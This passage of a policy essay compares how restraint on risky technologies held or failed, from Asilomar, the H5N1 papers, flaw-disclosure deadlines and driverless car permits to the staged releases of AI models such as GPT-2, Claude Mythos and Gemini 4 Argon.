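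Loosening the rules was harder than writing them, because the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, and any proposed change could look like a breach. The first major revision, described in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, took until December 1978. It set up a procedure for further changes and required a broader committee, which gained 14 members, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The pause and the rules together probably set the field back by two or three years at most.

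It is harder to say what the delay prevented. No epidemic came out of a recombinant DNA laboratory in those years, but biologists came to think that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than they had feared, so the strict early containment may have prevented very little. It was still a reasonable precaution in 1975, when nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were.

Yi describes two other criticisms. The first is that Asilomar treated the risk as a technical problem for biologists, and left out wider ethical questions and the people whom the technology might affect. The second is that commercial interests were involved, out of public view. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and later argued that owning the patent would help it control how people used them. In the race to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University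 of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar. The breach did not release anything to the other laboratories, however, and gave them no reason to abandon their own precautions.

Researchers who held back also lost out. Mertz gave up her experiment, and the patents on the method went to Cohen and Boyer. Szilard had foreseen this problem when he asked for money for young physicists, but nobody at Asilomar set up a fund to address it.

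### Bird flu, 2011–17

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed roughly 60% of those known to have caught it. That year, two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered versions of the virus that spread more easily between mammals. Their results could help health officials recognise a natural strain that was becoming dangerous, but could also help somebody create a dangerous strain.

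The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should print the papers. The members deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and details. Official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show that the board was unanimous and judged that full publication would do more harm than good.

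The advice was not binding, so the decision stayed with the authors and the two journals. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to cut the papers, but only if the government developed a way to share the missing details. Officials said they were working on secure access for people with a legitimate need, such as those who track flu outbreaks. They did not get it working in time. By the following March, the board was still calling for such a system and said many of the obstacles were legal.

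Without it, the only choices were to give the details to everyone or to keep them from the health officials who could have used them. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, the researchers presented further data and clarified their findings, and the participants favoured publication. The board then met again to review revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections.

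According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near future, and that new information from the field made the findings more useful for tracking the virus. They also worried that other countries would stop sharing flu data if America appeared to be hiding results that could protect them. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper still gave too much help to someone with bad intentions, and that the health benefits would be slow to arrive because surveillance was too weak to use the findings.

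The board changed its mind partly because of new evidence, but it also seems to have changed its test. In the autumn it had weighed the harm of publishing against the benefit. In March it presumed that papers should be published unless the risk was direct, significant and near-term, or too great for any benefit to justify. An unchanged paper could fail the first test and pass the second, so the reversal doesn't show how much the board had learned in between.

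The US government accepted the advice in April. The Dutch government was separately reviewing Fouchier's work, so even a binding American decision could not have settled the matter. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, about six months after the announcement that the board wanted parts of them cut.

Flu scientists also delayed the research itself. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 of them then declared it over, saying that some countries had finished reviewing their policies and others nearly had. The United States had not finished, but Fouchier said they hadn't waited because no one knew how long the Americans would take. He planned to restart the part of his work that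 NIH didn't fund, while Kawaoka's work had to wait for the American rules.

The scientists who had stopped voluntarily could also decide when to start again. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also called the lack of an independent assessment regrettable, but said the year had produced better explanations of the safety measures and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Michael Osterholm, a board member who thought the research should continue, pointed out that nobody had worked out how to share the details safely.

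The next halt came in October 2014, when the American government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other respiratory viruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous or easier to spread in mammals. It followed a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, which raised doubts about safety even at high-security ones (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review. Under it, a panel from several disciplines would assess such projects before the government funded them (NIH, 2017, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). The decision now came before the research, when it was still possible to avoid producing the results, rather than after they existed.

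The rules have since changed again. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Replacing it took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, dates the replacement's approval to 20 July 2026. The new policy bans federal support for dangerous experiments of this kind. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that projects already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency wrote its own detailed requirements. So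 some of the delay came from the danger, and some from the time needed to replace the rules.

### Software flaws

Unlike the bird flu scientists, people who find software flaws usually know in advance how long they will wait to publish, because many work to a fixed deadline. The finder tells the vendor about the flaw privately and says when the details will become public. The finder alone decides whether to keep to that date, although someone else may discover the flaw and use it before then.

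Since 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, has normally published flaws 45 days after they are reported, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It makes exceptions in unusual cases, such as when criminals are already exploiting the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has given vendors 90 days since 2014. It gives only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and a vendor whose patch is nearly ready can get a short extension.

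Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing a software flaw makes vendors patch it faster. Using records from CERT/CC and a second database, they found that a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster. The result supports the disclosure-timing model's assumption that a vendor's speed depends on when the flaw is made public. But it measures what happens after publication, while a disclosure deadline is meant to get the patch released before publication.

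Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day policy from 2019 to 2021, and by its own count vendors fixed 351 of them, or about 93%. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline's effect is unclear, because there is no comparison group and most of the reports went to large companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which were improving their security for other reasons too. The figures do show that 90 days is enough for most flaws in well-resourced companies' products. A small vendor, or a maker of hospital equipment that has to test every change, may need longer.

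A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to work out what it repairs. Publishing the details on the same day would make it easier to attack everyone who hasn't updated yet. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting another 30 days before publishing the details if the vendor met the deadline. In July 2025 it started a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, but gives no technical details. This is meant to warn companies that build the flawed software into their own products, because they can be slow to pass on an existing fix.

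These policies therefore set separate dates for disclosing that a flaw exists, releasing the patch and publishing the technical details. The bird flu papers also had a part that everyone could safely read and a part that only some people needed, but when the papers arrived, no system existed for releasing the two parts separately.

### Driverless cars

California lets companies release driverless cars in stages set by law. A company first needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test its cars with a safety driver on board, then another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them to the public. The state opened the last two stages in 2018. A company that wants to carry passengers or charge fares also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. At each stage, the company must report crashes and other data, which the authorities can use to decide whether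 to allow the next.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October another car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and Waymo kept its permits. Cruise soon halted its driverless service throughout the country, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

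The DMV took 22 days to withdraw a technology it had allowed onto public roads, without stopping a competitor that had done nothing wrong. No one could have done this with a published paper. But staging depends on accurate reports from the company, because the regulator uses each stage to decide on the next, and the company has a strong reason to make itself look good when something has gone wrong.

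Waymo's record since then is encouraging. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo's cars, through January 2025, with human driving and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the estimate rests on very few serious crashes. The cars also hadn't driven far enough for a separate estimate of deaths. American drivers kill someone a little more than once per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would probably have had fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million.

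*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If cars cause deaths at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm). At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this chance falls to 5% after about 275 million miles, so driving that far without a death would give 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Developers could not meet a regulator's demand for this proof before release, because they could gather it only by releasing the cars.

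Waiting also leads to more deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled many possible futures, varying how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Over the long run, waiting never saved more lives than early release, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

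Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 400 lives a year. Releasing them then, instead of waiting 15 years until they are 90% safer, saves 6,000 lives even if they don't improve until the end of the 15 years. They would probably improve sooner, because they learn from driving.

The estimate assumes that releasing the early cars does not delay the better ones. At 90% safer, the same fleet would save 3,600 lives a year. If a scandal over the early cars led the public or the legislature to keep the better ones off the road for an extra two years, 7,200 people would die who could have been saved, more than the early release had saved. Cruise's collapse didn't have this effect on Waymo, but a worse accident might have. A regulator also has to know that the cars are 10% safer, which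 is hard to show with so few miles. The estimate is therefore a strong argument against waiting for near-perfect cars, but a weaker one for releasing cars that might be slightly safer or slightly less safe than human drivers.

### What made the delays hold

The cases differ in how many people had the technology, what they could undo, how quickly they could learn, and what happened if one of them went against the others.

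| Case | Who could release it | What they could undo | How quickly they learned | Could one dissenter end the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two leading laboratories, with others close behind | Nothing, once in print | Weeks | Yes, and Joliot did |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists, through a few journals | Nothing, once in print | Months | Not easily, if the editors held firm |
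| Recombinant DNA | Any well-equipped laboratory | An experiment, but perhaps not an escape | Years | No, a breach left other laboratories' precautions in place |
| Bird flu papers | Two teams and two journals | Nothing, once in print | Months | Yes, for each paper |
| Software flaws | The finder, and anyone else who finds the flaw | Much of the danger, with a patch | Days to months | Yes |
| Driverless cars | Companies with a permit | The permit, but not an injury | Millions of miles | No, the state can stop the cars |

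The success of restraint depended less on how many groups had the technology than on whether one person could release it for everyone. The 1939 fission delay failed with two leading laboratories, while the recombinant DNA rules survived with many more. Once Joliot published, Szilard's silence achieved almost nothing. When the insulin team broke the containment rules, it added a risk of its own but did not make anyone else's containment less useful.

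Delays also held better when somebody controlled something everyone needed, such as publication in a journal, a research grant or a permit. Appeals to conscience could start a delay quickly, as with recombinant DNA in 1974 and bird flu in 2012, but the people who had agreed to it could end it just as quickly. Funders and regulators took longer both to impose a delay and to lift it. The 2014 funding pause lasted more than three years, and the recombinant DNA rules were not substantially loosened for two and a half years.

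Decision-makers could more safely learn from use when they could reverse a release. California could let Cruise carry passengers and later withdraw permission. The bird flu board had to decide on the papers before anyone had tried to misuse them, and publication couldn't have been undone if the board had been wrong. Laboratory containment made it easier to reverse a decision about an organism that might otherwise spread permanently.

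Five cases can suggest such patterns but can't establish them, partly because some kinds of delay are more likely to be recorded than others. Historians write about delays that ended in an argument, a reversal or a bomb. If a laboratory shelved a dangerous result in 1985 and nobody rediscovered it, the delay succeeded completely, but historians don't know about it. They would also miss a useful technology that someone dropped out of needless fear. Even the well-known cases may not deserve their reputations. People have cited Asilomar as a success so often that MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, published a 67-page report by Katja Grace to check whether the basic story was true.

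No one knows what would have happened otherwise. The Germans might have corrected their carbon measurement without Fermi's figure, or they might have read it and still failed to build a reactor. Pollack may have prevented a cancer outbreak by contacting Berg in 1971, or he may only have stopped a graduate student's experiment.

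## AI models released in stages by their developers

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can admit a few users, see what happens, and then widen the service or close it, as California did with driverless cars. OpenAI did not have this control in its first staged release, in 2019, because it published weights at every stage and could not take them back. Developers have since staged releases by interface, user, function and the date the weights are published.

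### By size: GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, another word for weights. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (OpenAI's early announcements put the first three at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

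OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use language models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI also knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give everyone else time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a review of large AI models, lists three uses for that time: testing for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society adapt.

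Dividing the release by size was convenient because larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI could study a weaker version before deciding on a stronger one. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human work that took, how strong demand was for harmless uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged the 355-million-parameter version substantially less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train an equivalent. This was an early use of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

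A few outsiders could study the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues describe four partners. Cornell University tested how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's writing after further training on a specialised subject. Cornell's work suggested that each increase in size made the text only a little harder for people to detect, which weakened the case for withholding the largest version.

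OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few had definite plans, and the people involved seemed to lack the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the February announcement prompted this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI may have attracted some of the interest it was worried about by announcing the danger. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and skilled criminals are harder to observe, so the monitoring mainly provided evidence about amateurs.

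In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest one. By November, other groups had published larger models, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The last few months of the delay were therefore probably more useful as practice in staged release than as a safeguard against misuse.

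Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of stopping academics from checking its results. Some argued that a full release would teach people to distrust text, much as Photoshop had taught them to distrust photographs. The publicity charge is hard to test, because a sincere warning also attracts attention. The complaint about access is stronger, since OpenAI chose its own partners and each agreement took long negotiations. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report.

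In May, OpenAI partly answered the Photoshop argument by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each version. Researchers could use these to build detectors, and anyone could read the largest version's output without being able to run it.

### By interface: GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights for any size of the model. In June 2020 it opened an API to customers admitted from a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021. In *OpenAI API* (2020), the company said a hosted service would let it cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam. It also said the income would help pay for its research, and that most organisations would struggle to run such a large model themselves.

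The hosted service also made misuse easier to study, because OpenAI could see what customers used GPT-3 for and didn't have to search forums for signs of it. But outside researchers depended on OpenAI for access and couldn't examine the model's parameters.

OpenAI also released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in stages. In April 2022 it admitted a small number of trusted users and started a waiting list. In July it began inviting a million people from the list, and in September it opened the service to everyone. It used the time to improve its filters against violent, sexual and political images. At first it didn't let users upload pictures of real people's faces to edit, but it lifted this ban in September, saying it had improved its safeguards.

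### By user: Claude Mythos Preview

A waiting list limits how many people use a system at once, but people who want to misuse it can still join. Anthropic chose users more carefully for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had held back since February 2026. On 7 April, it gave the model to selected partners because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

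Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The free use mattered because volunteers maintain much open-source software and might not have been able to pay.

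Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. The company planned to shift its support towards those tasks. It also extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

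About 200 organisations could then use the model. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools, so it had admitted at most one in a thousand of them. The project could still protect outsiders through software updates, but these would not protect a hospital that wrote its own software.

Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, which limited the value of a long delay. But it said that a general release would need very robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet produced. The system card for the public version, Claude Fable 5, appeared a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards that week or decided that less robust ones were good enough. When a stage is meant to last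 until safeguards are ready, outsiders can't easily check whether they are unless the developer defines "ready" in advance.

### By user: Gemini 4 Argon

Google at first expected to do without special models for cyber defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, Google executive DeSouza told customers not to expect a separate cyber version and recommended a strong general model with suitable tools and controls. His colleague Yinon Costica added that defenders know far more about their own systems than attackers do, and get better results when they give that knowledge to a general model. If he is right, defenders have an advantage even when both sides use the same model.

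By July 2026 Google had changed its approach. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Google is launching three new AI models* that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and patches software flaws, would initially go only to governments and trusted partners. On 2 September Google started Fairwind, a permanent programme for such access, with a newer version of the model. Google said in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the new capabilities. It gave priority to governments, operators of essential services and makers of widely used software.

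Fairwind already had more than 650 partners, over three times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June. Partners could give access only to their own security teams and had to use protections such as multi-factor authentication. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that they could not resell or share their access. These rules address the risk that an approved organisation gives access to someone Google would have rejected.

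On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a general model for long software, legal and financial tasks, and restricted it to Fairwind partners and other trusted testers. Thousands of Google employees were already using it. In a post quoted by BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote, "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach." Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, and gave no date for wider access. It said that Argon had already found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

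Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* quotes a second reason from Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product. She said the restricted start gave Google more confidence and put the model "in the hands of defenders as soon as possible". These aims call for different testers. Security teams are well placed to find software flaws, but Google also needed to know how lawyers, accountants and ordinary subscribers would use the model, and whether criminals could get around its refusals.

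On 13 October, after a 13-day wait, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. People on Google's free plan still couldn't use it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* reports that Google also extended Fairwind to hundreds more security partners that day.

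Thirteen days is long enough to correct a filter that blocks too much or too little, but too short for most repairs to other companies' software, which took an average of 52 days in Project Zero's figures for 2021. If a partner had reported a flaw on Argon's first day, the vendor would probably still have been fixing it when the public got access.

However, Argon normally refuses requests from the public that could help with cyberattacks. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, approved security teams could use it without those guardrails. The defenders therefore kept an advantage after 13 October for as long as the refusals worked.

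### By function: Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, sold under two names. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and any customer can use it. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. Security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another.

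The safeguards seem to have little effect on most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to the safeguards. But these scores are averages over many tasks, and a biologist whose project falls in a blocked area could lose most of the model's usefulness until she got approval.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it also restricted a function for a different reason. As Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts, the company planned to make the model less effective at helping to develop other frontier models, without telling the user. It said that it did not want to speed up developers who might not take adequate precautions, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it switched to passing these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and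 telling the user. (The American government soon forced Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time.)

When a developer secretly limits one of a model's functions, malicious users have a harder time working out how to avoid the limit, but honest users can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or from the restriction. The developer also learns less from a staged release, because users who don't know about a limit can't report that it has blocked legitimate work.

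OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar form. The rollout began with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, according to the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

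Astra's general release took only days, but the release of its most dangerous function had no set end date. From this kind of arrangement, a developer can learn how approved defenders use the full version and how often the public version refuses legitimate requests.

### By date of the weights

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can offer a hosted service first. Recent models released this way include Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Stability AI planned to do the same with Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked before it published them.

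Hosting a model on the developer's servers before publishing its weights can reveal what people want from it and which requests get past its safeguards. But a month without incidents is weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe, because hosted users can't remove those safeguards. To learn what modified versions could do, the developer would have to retrain the model for dangerous tasks during the hosted period, or let trusted outsiders do it.

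The hosted period may also be too short. Solaiman notes that there is no standard time between stages, and that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. If the developer has promised to publish the weights on a fixed date and would do so whatever it found, it has delayed the release without really staging it.

### Why staging moved from size to identity and function

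OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages by size because the smaller versions were less useful for misuse but still good enough for some research. Staging by size would work badly for a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill in cybersecurity comes directly from its general ability to understand and modify complex software. A smaller version too weak to break into a bank's systems would probably also be too weak to find the flaws in them.

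OpenAI released the weakest version of GPT-2 to everyone first, then released stronger ones. Anthropic gave its strongest model to a few organisations and then widened access, an order that meets defenders' need for the strongest version first. Starting with the weakest model suits a danger to which the public can adapt by becoming more sceptical, while starting with a few organisations suits a danger that specialists can repair, as long as they get the model before attackers do.

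Identity also matters because many cyber requests look the same whether or not the user is honest. A bank's engineer and a thief could both ask a model to find a way into the same program. A filter that checks only the request must block both or allow both, but a developer that knows who the engineer works for can help her and refuse the thief. An identity check fails if the thief steals her password or works for the bank.

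Anthropic's verification programme for security teams now covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as its Mythos models. The developer can therefore make a general model widely available while keeping its strongest cyber functions restricted.

| Model | First step | Open to ordinary customers | Time between | Still restricted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | Nothing in the model |
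| GPT-3 | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months | Weights |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Nearly 6 months | Weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | June 2026, through its successor Fable 5 | 2 months | Weights, risky cyber and biology functions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Planned for the following days | Days | Weights, strongest cyber functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026, for paying users | 13 days | Weights, access without the usual cyber guardrails |

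The times in the table have become much shorter since GPT-3, but developers haven't necessarily become less cautious, because they can still withhold dangerous capabilities after a model becomes generally available. OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2 to the public, while approved organisations may be the only ones able to use Mythos without its safeguards for years.

Staging releases by user and function also benefits developers commercially. Stratechery argues that AI companies lose money on their best models because rivals copy them cheaply, so they want direct relationships with customers and usage data. Anthropic started keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data for safety and would not train models on it, though Stratechery expected that it eventually would. Stratechery still accepts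 that the cautious release of Mythos was probably justified and that Anthropic sincerely believes its own reasons.

Anthropic's willingness to accept a safeguard that gives it less data can help separate the two motives. The company has announced a system that checks for misuse inside the customer's own infrastructure, so it needn't keep the prompts and answers. Making this system widely available would be some evidence that Anthropic wanted the data mainly for safety. A restriction on helping rivals build models is harder to interpret, because it would serve Anthropic's interests even if the models were harmless.

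### Whether small improvements need staging

Most new models are only slightly better than those already on sale, and sceptics argue that such releases don't need to be staged. If people have used a similar model for months without serious harm, a few weeks of limited access to the new one will probably reveal little. They also consider staging unnecessary if a developer has tested the model thoroughly, left a margin for error, and can detect and block misuse after release.

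This argument holds for many releases, but its last condition is hard to meet. Anthropic admitted in June 2026 that it did not yet have the safeguards it needed for Mythos-level cyber capabilities. Staging is most useful when a developer can't rely on its tests or safeguards, because a staged release limits the damage from whatever they miss.

A small improvement in a model's general ability can cause a large increase in a dangerous one. Suppose a break-in requires 20 consecutive steps, and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the break-in about 12% of the time. If its success rate at each step rises to 98%, it completes the break-in about 67% of the time. A test of single steps would show a modest improvement, but break-ins would succeed more than five times as often. The effect is smaller if the model can retry a failed step.

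Mythos Preview is the best-known example of such a jump, but later versions have also improved quickly. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 succeeded on 78.3% of one set of tasks that required rediscovering known software flaws, and Mythos 5.2 on 89.6%. The new version failed about half as often, although its number suggests a minor update. Developers therefore have to measure the dangerous ability itself when deciding whether to stage a release, rather than rely on the version number or the average score.

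Argon is a better example for the sceptics. Voice of Sikkim reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, rated it level with GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. Argon's launch therefore probably added little to what ordinary customers could already do, and the 13-day wait may have made little difference to them. The continuing limit on Argon's cyber functions is easier to justify, because Astra's public version also blocked advanced cyber requests.

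A series of releases can add up to a large increase in dangerous capabilities even if each model looks harmless compared with the one before. A developer could guard against this by comparing each new model with the last one it released in stages. For example, its rule might be to stage the release of any model that completes at least 10 percentage points more of a set of dangerous tasks than the model it is compared with. If five successive releases each add 3 points, none would trigger the rule when compared with the one before, but the fourth would be 12 points above the last staged release and would trigger it.

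## AI releases delayed, halted or cancelled, and by whom

The companies that released GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Argon in stages wanted to release them and chose the stages themselves. Other AI models have been delayed because a company feared for its reputation, a government intervened, or the model did badly in tests. Companies usually cite safety or the law as the reason for such delays, and outsiders can rarely check whether that is true.

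### Google's LaMDA and the search business

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 to found a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

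OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up. But Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to users in America and Britain on 21 March.

Nothing suggests that LaMDA became much safer in the 16 weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google's launch so soon after a rival's points to the replacement effect, since Google had search advertising to protect, which brought in $162 billion in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, also told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

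Concern for reputation also fits the timing, because people are less likely to blame a company for a faulty chatbot when millions already use a competitor's. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it invented convincing nonsense. ChatGPT also made things up, but users were more forgiving of OpenAI. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day when an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a telescope.

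These two explanations are hard to separate, since Google's reputation was worth so much partly because of its search business. A 1% fall in search revenue after a scandal would have cost Google $1.6 billion a year, whereas OpenAI had no search business. Google's executives may also have sincerely thought LaMDA unsafe in 2021, then decided in 2023 that a second chatbot would add little to the harm ChatGPT was already doing.

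### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable models. It released Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, saying the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic had no older product to protect, so the replacement effect can't explain this delay. The timing fits the reason it gave, because a second good chatbot would do less to start a race after ChatGPT. The timing would also make sense if the young company lacked the staff and computers to run a popular service. Anthropic didn't publish its explanation until the month it began selling Claude, so nobody could have held it to the policy during the delay.

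Even if Anthropic's stated reason was its only reason, holding Claude back could delay the race only until another company launched. The decision delayed it by at most about seven months, the time between Anthropic finishing Claude and the release of ChatGPT.

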